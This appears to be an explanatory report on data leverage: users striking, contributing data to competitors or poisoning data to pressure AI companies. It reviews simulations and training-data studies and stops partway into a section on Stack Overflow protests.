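# Data strikes and deliberate data poisoning as user pressure on AI companies

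## What data leverage is and how user data reaches AI models

Data leverage is the influence people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. Companies build chatbots, search engines and recommender systems partly from posts, ratings, clicks and conversations, which users mostly supply without pay. Users who object to something a company does could therefore withhold or delete their data (a data strike), give it to a competitor (conscious data contribution), or supply false or harmful data to make the company's systems behave worse or differently (data poisoning). Researchers call each of these a data lever.

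The people who developed the idea of data leverage in the 2010s, before ChatGPT, were mostly thinking of social networks, targeted advertising and film recommendations. Their proposals ranged from trade unions for Facebook users to browser extensions that click on every advertisement. Language models complicate the idea because user data enters them at several points. A change in the data can take minutes or more than a year to show in the product, depending on where it enters.

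### Where user data enters an AI product

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. This text includes forum answers, reviews, blog posts and code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 that it trained the model on material from the public web, on datasets both public and private, and on synthetic data, which other models had produced. Its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects the web pages. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for a related model, Claude Opus 5, the crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate". Robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and people who only post on the site have no say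 in it.

Changes at this stage take time to affect a model. A post must be online when the crawler visits and pass the developer's filters, and it has no effect until the developer has trained and released a model. In August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic had added a notice about events of that June and July because they happened after the model's training data ended. A user who deleted every post in July would have changed nothing in that model's weights. The deletion could affect only a successor trained on a new crawl, which usually takes months to arrive and can take more than a year. Even then, an old copy of the posts may be just as useful to the developer.

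In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant. One common method uses preference data, which people create by picking the better of two answers to the same question or by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. Paid raters supply much of this data, and ordinary users supply some when a company decides to use their ratings. Since a developer can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, new ratings can affect the assistant within weeks or months.

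Usage logs record what people type into a product, which results they choose and where they give up. These logs are the main training data for a recommender system, and if the operator updates the system continually, a change in users' behaviour may alter its recommendations within days or even hours. A chatbot company can train on conversations if the user's settings allow it, but they do not affect the model until a later round of training. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), a blog post that restates the case for data leverage in light of current AI, advises people to opt out of such training by default so that they keep something to bargain with.

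Retrieval supplies data to a model without training it. When somebody asks a question, the product searches the web or another document store, fetches a few pages and gives the model their text to use in its answer. Editing or deleting a page can change answers as soon as the search index updates, sometimes within minutes and commonly within days. Commercial contracts also distinguish retrieval from training. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, describes partnerships that may include the right to display a partner's content to users, access to non-public archives, or both.

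Evaluation data, which need not be used to train the model, consists of test questions, expert grading and votes on rival answers. Companies use it to decide which version of a model to release, what to fix and what to advertise. If the expert graders withdraw, the model doesn't change, but the company no longer knows how good it is at their subject and cannot prove it to customers. This affects the next release or sale. *A Short Guide* suggests that leverage through evaluation data might be especially strong in the short term, because general-purpose models are now used in many specialised fields where perhaps ten people can judge their work.

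A data strike withholds data from a future product but leaves the current one running, unlike a factory walkout, which stops production. The exceptions are retrieval systems and recommender systems that update quickly, which a strike can affect while they are in use.

### Unions for data, and noise as resistance

The comparison with labour goes back to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) attacked the bargain in which internet users get free services but are not paid for their data. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier co-wrote, argued that firms treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it, when it would be fairer and more productive to treat it as work and pay for it. The paper put part of the blame on monopsony, a market in which a few large buyers can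 hold down the price they pay. Some of its evidence came from a Microsoft scheme that gives people loyalty points for searching on Bing, where the number of searches by active members changed only slightly with the size of the reward.

Users who sell their data and hardly react to its price are easy to underpay. They may also be hard to persuade to strike, because someone who searches with or without a reward evidently wants the answers.

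Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues considered three possible sources of countervailing power. Rival companies might pay for data in order to catch up (they named Microsoft, where two of them worked, as a possible beneficiary). Governments could give users the right to withdraw their data and move it elsewhere. Users could also form a "data labor union" that could call a strike because it controlled access to its members' data. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl described such a union in more detail. They started from the premise that an individual cannot credibly threaten to withdraw data from Facebook or Google. Their union would route members' Facebook accounts through its own platform. In a dispute, it could block that access, which would prevent members from quietly breaking the strike and deprive Facebook of data and advertising revenue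 at the same time. Network effects, which draw people to a service their friends use, would then work against Facebook, since few people would want to be seen there while their friends were striking.

Campaigners in the Netherlands founded a data labour union. Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union* reported that they hoped for "millions of members" but expected to be invited to negotiate with Facebook and Google well before reaching that number. Their demands were still under debate.

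People still dispute whether clicking on things is work. Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, concedes that the everyday idea of work, which stresses effort and importance, mostly excludes it. But labour regulation is concerned with people's bargaining position in a labour market, and in that respect users resemble workers fairly closely. A platform with a billion users loses almost nothing when one of them leaves, while the user may lose contact with friends, a purchase history or a livelihood.

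Data leverage also draws on obfuscation, a tactic from privacy research that people can use without a union. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an essay adapted from their book *Obfuscation*, Brunton and Nissenbaum describe it as producing noise that imitates a real signal, which makes a collection of data more ambiguous and less valuable. They turn to noise because they think refusal is too hard, since a person who really avoided data collection would have to forgo many forms of credit and insurance and live far from the centres of business. In 2006, Nissenbaum helped write TrackMeNot, a browser extension that issues fake searches. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Obfuscate* traces it to the US Department of Justice's request for Google's search logs. A later extension, AdNauseam, loads and clicks every advertisement on a page.

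Obfuscation has modest aims. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* lists adding to the time or cost of separating bad data from good as one of its purposes, and Brunton and Nissenbaum see some value even in the "mere gesture" of refusal. Anyone who wants a concession from a company needs to do more, because a gesture that doesn't harm the company gives it no reason to concede.

### The 2021 framework

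Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) brought the two traditions together in *Data Leverage*. They define data leverage as "the power derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". They say a group exerts it when it influences an organisation by taking, or threatening to take, data-related actions that harm the organisation's technologies or help those of its competitors. According to Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?*, the concessions they had in mind ranged from new privacy practices to a share of the profits.

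In this framework, people on a data strike can withhold data, for example by leaving a service or by using it with a tracking blocker. They can also delete data, but this tactic depends on the law. A company loses little if it erases the data but keeps the model it trained on them, which the framework terms data laundering. The precedent it cites for preventing this is from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had built from them. Strikers could also target their action by recruiting the heaviest users, or by deleting only their ratings of one film genre so that recommendations fail only for that genre.

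Data poisoning can be as simple as leaving a playlist of music the user dislikes running in an empty room, or complex enough to require machine-learning research. Conscious data contribution means starting to use a competitor's product in order to give the competitor data, or exporting old data from one company and giving it to another. Dissatisfied Reddit users contributed data in this way when they moved to rival sites such as Voat in 2015.

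Vincent and colleagues compare the levers on three scales.

| Data lever | Barrier to entry | Legal and ethical problems | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate | Lower | Moderate |
| Data poisoning | Higher | Higher | Moderate |
| Conscious data contribution | Lower | Moderate | Moderate |

The barriers are mainly habit, time and skill. People find it hard to give up a service that benefits them, and a strike tends to hurt the strikers first, because a recommender system with less data about them gives them worse recommendations. Poisoning data takes time and bandwidth, often coordination, and, for the more effective attacks, a technical education, so it is available mainly to people who are already fairly privileged. People who give their data to a competitor can keep using the original product.

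Nobody needs permission to stop using a website, but poisoning data involves deceit and may break computer abuse laws, depending on the country and the case. Giving data away can also cause harm, because data about one person often reveals something about others, as genetic data does about relatives, and the donated data may improve a technology that is harmful no matter who uses it.

Data strikes, data poisoning and giving data to a competitor all get the same rating for impact, but for different reasons. The accuracy of a machine-learning system typically rises steeply with the first data and then levels off. A small strike against a company with billions of users therefore has almost no effect, and only a very large one substantially reduces accuracy. The same small group can do much more for a young competitor, whose accuracy is still rising steeply with new data. In one cited simulation,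 about a fifth of users gave a competitor around 80% of the best performance it could have reached. Poisoning does not follow the same pattern, since a small amount of well-designed bad data can do disproportionate damage. But if the company finds and deletes the bad data, poisoning has the same effect as a strike and takes much more work.

These marks reflect researchers' judgement, based on the literature on each lever. Nobody had measured the levers side by side. The comparison also predates ChatGPT, and some of it has changed since. *A Short Guide* acknowledges that larger training sets have made small strikes weaker against general-purpose models, but argues that switching has become easier because chat histories are mostly text and simple to export.

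### Boycotts, privacy tools, jokes and fraud

Several other activities resemble data leverage. The closest is the boycott, in which people stop using or buying a product. A boycott usually cuts off data as well, which is why Posner and Weyl could describe their strike as both. But an Amazon customer who keeps buying and stops leaving ratings and reviews is on a data strike without boycotting anything. Conversely, when a chatbot subscriber who opted out of training long ago cancels, the company loses a fee but very little data that it could have trained on.

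Privacy protection and data strikes have different purposes but may use the same technique. A tracking blocker deprives an advertising company of data whatever the user's motive. One person who installs AdNauseam just to be left alone by Google exerts no data leverage, because the 2021 definition requires a group that influences an organisation. A few hundred thousand such people might exert some, even if they never agreed on a demand. Nicholas Vincent, the framework's lead author, raised that possibility in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* in 2021, just after Google had announced that it would stop tracking individuals across the web for advertising. He thought such tools might have contributed to that decision, but added that only the company really knows how well such a movement has worked.

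Vandalism can do similar damage to data poisoning, but it comes with no demand that a company could meet. Jokers have put nonsense into Wikipedia several times, for example, which has harmed search engines and other products that draw on it. The campaign to attach sexually explicit Google results to the name of Rick Santorum, a former US senator, is harder to classify. Vincent and colleagues list it as an example of data poisoning because its participants corrupted a company's product for a political purpose. But the campaign was aimed at Santorum and put no pressure on Google to change its conduct.

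Sellers who post fake reviews of their own goods, a practice researchers call shilling, manipulate a system for profit and want it to keep working. Uber and Lyft drivers who give the app false information about their availability are harder to classify if they do it together to push up fares, because they are workers pressuring a company through its data but also making money by deceiving its system. One way to decide is to ask whether they would stop if the company raised their pay, which would mean they were using the false data to bargain.

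### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. Reconstructed from their work, it runs as follows:

1. The company depends on data that users produce.
2. The users control that data.
3. A feasible number of users can do noticeable damage by withholding, redirecting or corrupting it.
4. The company cannot cheaply filter out the bad data or replace what is missing.
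5. Faced with the damage, the company will give way rather than fight.

If all five conditions hold, users can extract concessions. For the action to be defensible too, the harm to bystanders must be acceptable. The conditions differ slightly for conscious data contribution, where users damage a company by strengthening its competitor. The competitor must have the money and customers to use the data, because better data alone will not end a company's dominance.

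The first premise seems to hold for the public as a whole, but this is part of the problem with the third. The more people a company draws on, the less it needs any particular group of them. *A Short Guide* illustrates this with invented numbers. One contributor among ten might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while one among ten million might add a thousandth of a percentage point. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues were more hopeful. They agreed that additional data quickly loses value for any single simple task, but argued that larger quantities make harder and more valuable tasks possible, so returns across a whole business may fall slowly or even rise. If they are right, a large strike hurts a company more than the learning curve of one recommender system would suggest. A small group would still have little leverage unless its members hold data that hardly anyone else has.

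Users' control over their data, the second premise, is limited. They can stop producing new data, but they cannot take back copies that a crawler has already made, and many do not try to delete what they leave behind. Vincent and colleagues cite research finding that only a minority of people who quit the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or delete their personal data.

AI companies are already replacing public and user data with other sources. The system card for Claude Fable 5 lists private datasets and synthetic data among the model's training material, and OpenAI obtains data through partnerships. *A Short Guide* accepts that companies will try to reduce their dependence on public and user data, but argues that this "pushes leverage toward scarce data". That seems right, though ordinary users do not gain from this shift as a medical specialist or the owner of an archive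 may.

WhatsApp is the obvious early example of a company giving way to users. In January 2021, millions of people deleted the app and moved to competitors after its owner, Facebook, announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook postponed the change. MIT Technology Review presented this as a possible case of data leverage, but it could as easily have been an ordinary loss of customers, and outsiders cannot tell which it was. Protesters cannot see whether their action is working either, so they have little to show the people they hope to recruit. Vincent and colleagues imagine a more direct bargain, in which a group poisons some of its data and offers the "antidote" in return for a concession. This gives the group leverage only while the company cannot find the bad data by itself, so it depends on the fourth premise.

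Data poisoning can harm bystanders because few systems serve only their owners. False profiles on a dating site make it worse for other people looking for a partner. Poisoned data could also end up in tools that block hate speech or support medical decisions. Vincent and colleagues are most wary of attacks on shared resources such as Wikipedia, which would hurt readers everywhere and companies that nobody meant to target. They note that everyone suffers when such a resource gets worse, while the largest firms gain most when it improves because they have the computing power to exploit it.

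### How many people already protest

Whether a feasible number of users could do damage depends partly on how many are willing to act. *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) reports an early 2019 survey of 398 adult web users in the United States about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Thirty percent had stopped or changed their use of at least one of these companies' products because they disapproved of its values or actions. Another 19% were interested in doing so, for a total of 48% (the figures are rounded).

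A survey of 463 people in 2017 had found only 9%. Some of that rise probably comes from a change in the questions. The earlier survey defined a boycott as stopping use of a product or using it much less, while the later one also counted people who had only changed how they used it. The researchers also hired a different survey firm for each round, and they urge caution about the comparison.

The motives fit the theory well. Protesters most often objected to companies profiting from user data (59 mentions) and to loss of privacy (57). The researchers counted 93 cases in which a respondent had stopped using a company's products entirely. They also counted 129 uses of protest tactics by people who kept using the products, including ad blockers (41), fake accounts or fake data (27), private browsing (24) and anti-tracking extensions (18). A few Americans were therefore already feeding companies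 false data as a form of protest more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Among people who wanted to protest but had not started, the most common obstacle was the lack of an alternative product.

Li and colleagues inferred from the 30% figure that protesters were probably already degrading the targeted companies' systems, because simulated strikes of that size make a recommender system noticeably worse for everyone who stays. But the figure is a total across five companies. Facebook, the most unpopular of them, faced protest from 18% of respondents, and Google from 5%. Some of those people only blocked advertisements, which deprives a company of revenue and some tracking data but not of their posts and ratings. The protesters surveyed also acted individually, with no common demand that a company could have met.

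*A Short Guide* notes that QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants in 2026. The figure does not show how many of them had stopped using ChatGPT, or how many had previously let OpenAI train on their conversations.

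## Withholding data and giving it to a competitor

The claim that a strike by 30% of users would noticeably damage a recommender system comes from a simulation. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) took real film ratings, removed those of hypothetical strikers, retrained the recommender on the rest and measured how much worse it became. The damage looks tiny or large depending on the metric, and the strikers themselves suffered more than half of it.

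### A simulated strike against a film recommender

The ratings came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose data researchers have used for decades. The smaller of the two datasets, MovieLens 1M, holds a million ratings of one to five stars, given by 6,040 users to 3,706 films. The larger, MovieLens 20M, holds 20 million ratings. Vincent and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a well-known algorithm that represents each user and each film as a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

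To measure the effects of both users who withhold data and users who leave, the researchers devised "surfaced hits". A hit is a film that the user gave at least four stars. Suppose the researchers hold back twenty of a user's ratings for testing, and twelve of those films are hits. The recommender ranks the twenty films by predicted rating. If nine of its top twelve are hits, it has surfaced nine of the user's twelve hits. The system's score is the sum of these counts over all users. With everybody's data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits in the smaller dataset.

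In the simulation, a striker deletes all past ratings but keeps using the site as a guest, so the site can only rank films for that person by average rating. A boycotter deletes the ratings and leaves, and so contributes zero hits. Surfaced hits fell from 77.4% to 53.9% when a random 30% of users boycotted the site, but only to 76.7% when the same share went on strike.

Nearly all of the boycott's effect comes from losing the users themselves. If 30% of users leave, about 30% of the hits go with them, which lowers the score to roughly 54.2% even if the recommender gets no worse.

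### Why 0.7 points can be half the benefit

MovieLens users tend to give high ratings, so even a randomly ordered list scores well. A single list for everyone, ranked by average rating, scores only 1.4 points below the personalised recommender, so personalisation adds just 1.4 points in this dataset. A strike that lowers the score by 0.7 points therefore removes about half of that benefit (50.2% before rounding). A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999.

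The harm a data strike does to a company depends on how much the company earns from personalisation. Vincent and colleagues cite Netflix staff, who credit personalisation with two to four times as much engagement with recommended titles and with $1 billion in revenue. A 30% strike wouldn't necessarily cost Netflix half a billion dollars, because Netflix also learns from what people watch, and the simulation used only star ratings. Quartz, a business news site, reported that Netflix's algorithm would lose half its "predictive power" if about 55 million subscribers deleted their data. But the simulation contained no Netflix data, and the simulated strike halved only a small advantage over a list of averages.

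Personalisation was worth more in the larger dataset, 3.3 points, yet a 30% strike destroyed only 37.0% of that benefit. Strikers lose all their personalisation whatever the dataset's size, because the site has none of their ratings to work from, so a strike by 30% of users removes about 30% of the total benefit. The rest of the loss depends on how much worse the recommendations get for the other 70%. These users lost 25.4% of their benefit in MovieLens 1M and just 4.2% in MovieLens 20M, which adds about 18 percentage points to the total loss in the smaller dataset and 3 in the larger. The resulting estimates, 48% and 33%, are a little below the published totals but account for most of the difference between the datasets.

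A dataset with twenty times as many ratings usually includes many other people with a striker's tastes, so the remaining data already contain most of what the striker could have added. In the larger dataset, 77% of users had to strike before the others lost as much as they did in the smaller one when 30% struck.

A data strike against a very large recommender system mostly worsens the strikers' own recommendations. This can still hurt a company that earns money from those recommendations, but the strikers have to put up with a worse service for as long as the dispute lasts.

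Vincent and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on a strike's effect, because they could not simulate people leaving a site once its recommendations got worse. Other assumptions in the simulation favor the strikers. The company deletes all of their old ratings, retrains its model, and never responds to the strike, for example by learning from viewing habits instead.

### Strikes by people with similar tastes

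A strike can worsen recommendations more for people similar to the strikers than for users overall. To test this, the researchers had half of a group strike, such as half of all women or half of all horror fans, and compared the effect on the group's other half with the effect on non-strikers outside the group. The ratio of the first effect to the second is above 1 when the strike hurts people like the strikers more than it hurts others.

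| Group in which half strike | Change in hits, rest of the group | Change in hits, everyone outside it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | −0.27% | −0.03% | 9.02 |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% | 7.16 |
| Aged 56 and over | −0.18% | −0.03% | 6.97 |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% | 4.24 |
| Most active 10% of raters | −0.76% | −0.45% | 1.71 |
| Aged 25–34 | −0.38% | −0.30% | 1.28 |
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% | 1.11 |
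| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% | −2.26 |

A recommender predicts what a horror fan will like largely from the ratings of people with similar tastes, so if half of those people leave, it has few others to learn from. Men supplied three quarters of the ratings in this dataset, so their tastes shape everyone's recommendations, and a strike by men makes recommendations worse for everyone about equally.

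The changes are very small. A strike by artists slightly improved recommendations for other artists, which suggests that some of the changes are noise. Vincent and colleagues also checked whether groups with more unusual tastes had higher ratios. The ordinary correlation was moderate (0.55), but a rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme cases, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A few groups, such as the under-18s, may therefore account for most of the pattern.

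A strike harms the service most for users who resemble the strikers, which can help or hinder an organiser. A strike by horror fans might drive other horror fans to a rival site. But if women strike against a company that discriminates against women, the service gets worst for other women, some of whom may have no good alternative. The company can also simulate strikes, with much better data than outsiders have, and work out which groups it can safely ignore.

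### Diminishing returns favour the smaller company

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of data used to train it. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) includes one for a model that sorts photographs into ten classes. With 1% of the training images, the model was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 84% of the time with 20% of them, so the remaining 80% could add at most 16 percentage points.

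Losing a fifth of the images therefore does little harm to the performance of a data-rich company's model, while a newcomer that receives the same fifth gets most of the performance it would get from the full set.

Vincent and Hecht simulated this with two imaginary firms, a data-rich Large Co. and a data-poor Small Co. Between 1% and 50% of users gave their data to Small Co., deleted them from Large Co., or did both. The firms competed on four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which items Pinterest users would interact with, sorting the photographs and spotting toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. Accuracy at one task is hard to compare with accuracy at another, so the researchers defined a common scale, data leverage power:

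data leverage power = (small − baseline) / (large − baseline)

Here "small" and "large" stand for the two firms' performance, and "baseline" for what a firm achieves with almost no data. Suppose the baseline is 50% accuracy, Large Co. reaches 100% and the contributed data bring Small Co. to 70%. Small Co. has gained 20 of a possible 50 points, a score of 0.4. If the contributors also delete their data from Large Co. and its accuracy drops to 90%, the score becomes 20 out of 40, or 0.5. The researchers scored a strike without any contribution by the share of Large Co.'s lead over the baseline that the strike destroys.

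The table shows what share of users had to contribute data for Small Co. to close a given part of the gap, with no strike against Large Co.

| Task | Half of the gap | 80% of the gap | 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest items | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Photographs | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Also deleting the data from Large Co. made little difference, adding at most 0.05 to the score when 30% of users took part. Strikes alone achieved far less than contributions whenever fewer than half of users took part.

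For the two recommenders, the finding that 20% of users can deliver 80% of the gain describes only how well Small Co. serves the people who gave it their data. When Vincent and Hecht tested the recommenders on a fixed set of users, many of whom had contributed nothing, performance rose only in proportion to participation. A competitor with data from a fifth of users can serve that fifth well, but it has to offer everyone else generic recommendations until they share their data too. The other two tasks involve no personalisation and showed no such difference.

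The size of the gap also matters. On toxic comments, even the baseline model scored 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and contributions from 20% of users raised this to 0.96. On film ratings, the same participation made Small Co.'s predictions about as accurate as those of the best systems of 2008. That might satisfy people who dislike Large Co. enough to switch, but perhaps not others.

Twenty percent of a big platform's users is also an enormous number of people. But if Large Co. held far more data than it needed, a smaller share would be enough to bring a competitor close to it.

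### From recommenders to chatbots

Vincent and Hecht noted that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 might be too expensive to study this way, because the method requires retraining a model dozens of times. Their results and the 2019 results apply only partly to language models.

The strikers' own loss of personalisation, the biggest component of the 2019 damage, largely disappears with chatbots. Apart from features that remember facts about a user, a chatbot answers a newcomer's question about as well as a regular customer's, and somebody who refuses to let the company train on their conversations gets the same model as everyone else. Strikers therefore lose almost nothing, but they also do little damage. They can still harm other users through the shared model, but that component of the 2019 damage shrank from 25.4% to 4.2% when the dataset grew.

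Giving data to a competitor also has less appeal when the competitor already has plenty. When *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* came out in March 2026, people were moving from OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was already a large developer that trained on web-scale text, and it probably had about as little to gain from more data as OpenAI did. OpenAI loses subscribers when people switch, but their conversations are unlikely to improve Claude much. They could matter more to a small developer, or to one that specialises in a narrow field.

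Vincent, who wrote the guide, concedes that strikes against a model's general abilities have become harder. He places more hope in expert evaluators and in "long-tail data", meaning material on rare subjects. He also thinks acting together has become easier, because language models can help organise a campaign and a capable AI agent can probably export whatever a company has stored about a user, even if the company designed the storage to keep that user from leaving.

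If he is right, removing ordinary websites from the training data should do little harm, and removing a specialised subject should do a lot.

### What models lose when websites opt out

Website owners can withhold text by blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer loses by respecting these blocks. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which was 8% of the text. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the full collection and another on the reduced one.

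Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model without the blocked sites averaged 42.8% and the model with them 42.5%, so the blocks did no measurable harm. The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the resulting model scored 42.6%.

One explanation is that a publisher controls its own website but not copies of its articles elsewhere. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 words or word fragments with the New York Times site. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the articles.

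The model without the blocked sites did somewhat worse on detailed questions about New York Times articles (27.5% correct, against 28.9%) and on facts that usually appear in tables and lists. Medicine showed the most consistent loss. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without the blocked sites and added the blocked medical sites for its last stretch of training. It scored 63.0% on questions drawn from biomedical research, compared with 61.4% for a model that finished training without them. The same addition brought no gain on those questions in a model with a much shorter training run. These are small models, and the researchers leave open whether larger ones would lose more.

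When a site starts blocking crawlers, a developer loses the pages already collected only if it removes them itself. Common Crawl, the web archive behind FineWeb-Edu and many other training sets, obeys robots.txt at the time of its visit, so it keeps pages from sites that blocked crawlers later. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes applying these later blocks retroactively, which removed more text in English than in other languages.

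Few websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably higher, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which misses many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

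Many of these opt-outs were default settings that the site owner did not choose. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, opts its shops out of AI training by default, which produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Without this default, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Where owners had to find a setting and turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did so. Persuading one hosting company to change its default may therefore withdraw more pages than a campaign aimed at thousands of site owners, though most of the owners may never know they are taking part.

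Popular sites in the five countries opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others. This makes it more surprising that Fan and colleagues found so little damage, since the 8% of text they removed came partly from major news, science and health publishers.

### What models lose when a subject disappears

The best evidence on removing a whole subject from training data comes from safety research, where developers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text with the medical material removed.

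The damage was severe but largely limited to medicine. When the researchers removed every document that a classifier had marked as medical, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed medical words and passages wherever they appeared, that fraction fell to less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

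The thirtieth is the more relevant figure for a strike by doctors or medical publishers. Even that is optimistic, because strikers can withdraw only the documents they control, and other people's writing would still mention their subject.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tried something closer to a strike. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text that contained only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. The model correctly predicted Rust-specific terms 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the documents. Of the Rust programs it wrote, 18% were valid enough to compile, compared with 45% for the other model.

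This supports Vincent's view that withholding data on a specialised subject can do real harm. But the withdrawal would have to be almost complete, because even with 97% of the Rust documents gone, the model learned a fair amount of Rust, partly from the remaining 3% and probably also from the rest of its training data.

The same researchers also showed how much a model can learn indirectly. They trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When these models first encountered a check, they ranked the human player's actual move above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models that had seen checks in training. The restricted models were worse at recognising which moves were legal, but they had learned most of what they needed to choose between the legal ones without ever seeing a check.

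The harm also takes little training to undo. When Marosi and Antal resumed training with all the Rust documents, the model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the training text that a new model would have needed to reach the same level. After further training equal to 13% of its original run, 37% of its programs compiled, against 41% for the model that had the Rust documents throughout. Their experiments with smaller skills suggest that such repairs take less training as a model's general ability improves.

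A strike by Rust programmers would therefore need nearly everyone to withhold their data until the dispute ended. If one large archive supplied its data, or some of the strikers settled, the company could repair much of the damage at little cost.

Languages with little text online may be more exposed. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a collection of writing in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and an experiment that left out one source at a time. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 0.7% of the documents, cut a model's score at recognising names of people, places and organisations by 47%, from about 20% to 10.3%. PDF books made up 0.6% of the documents but supplied 35% of the distinct words.

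The training runs were very short, and the test may have inflated the Wikipedia effect because it used a list of names compiled from Wikipedia. Still, a few hundred active writers in a small language could plausibly affect a model in a way that a few hundred writers of English can't. Pashto Wikipedia's editors could stop writing, but they couldn't withdraw their existing work, because its licence lets anyone reuse it.

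### Licensed text, synthetic text and scarce experts

A company that loses access to some of the web can look for text that nobody can withdraw. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Two models with 7 billion parameters trained on this text performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget, including Meta's first two Llama models of that size. The result shows that a developer can build a usable model without any striker's consent, but these models were modest by 2026 standards, so they are limited evidence about the strongest ones.

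Models trained only on openly licensed text do seem to be weaker. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets by training otherwise similar models on each. Two of the three openly licensed collections, including the one built from the Common Pile, produced weaker models than the best ordinary web collections. The third, MixtureVitae, nearly matched the web collection FineWeb-Edu on average, but almost entirely because of two tests that favour models trained on text resembling questions and instructions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that the choice and filtering of text matter as well as its licence, so a company might be able to close the gap by selecting text better.

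Companies can also buy data or have models write it. Vincent replies that this only moves leverage to whatever stays scarce, but that argument holds better for some subjects than for others. Synthetic text is probably a good substitute where a computer can check it. A company short of Rust code can have a model write thousands of programs and keep those that compile and pass tests. It can't check a model's advice on a rare disease this way, so it still needs somebody who knows the disease.

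That makes expert judgement the strongest case for small-group leverage, but the experts have to refuse together. If only ten people in the world can grade a model's answers on some subject, the company may need just one or two of them, and it can offer those two a lot of money. They would gain from being scarce, as any professional does, but the policy that the other eight objected to would stay in place. *A Short Guide* supports its claims about evaluators with research on human feedback and on tests that have become too easy for current models, but it gives no example of evaluators winning a concession by refusing to work.

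## Deleted and defaced posts on Stack Overflow and Reddit

People who post on real websites can rarely erase their old data just by deleting it, as strikers can in a simulated data strike. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of communities on the discussion site Reddit, and some users overwrote years of their own comments. In May 2024, programmers tried to remove their answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each company kept copies of the posts and could sell AI developers access to them.

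### Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators had already gone on strike over AI in 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the site had banned answers written with it because they were so often wrong, but in 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing AI-generated posts, which led to the strike. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the company negotiated with the moderators and agreed to let them remove such posts again.

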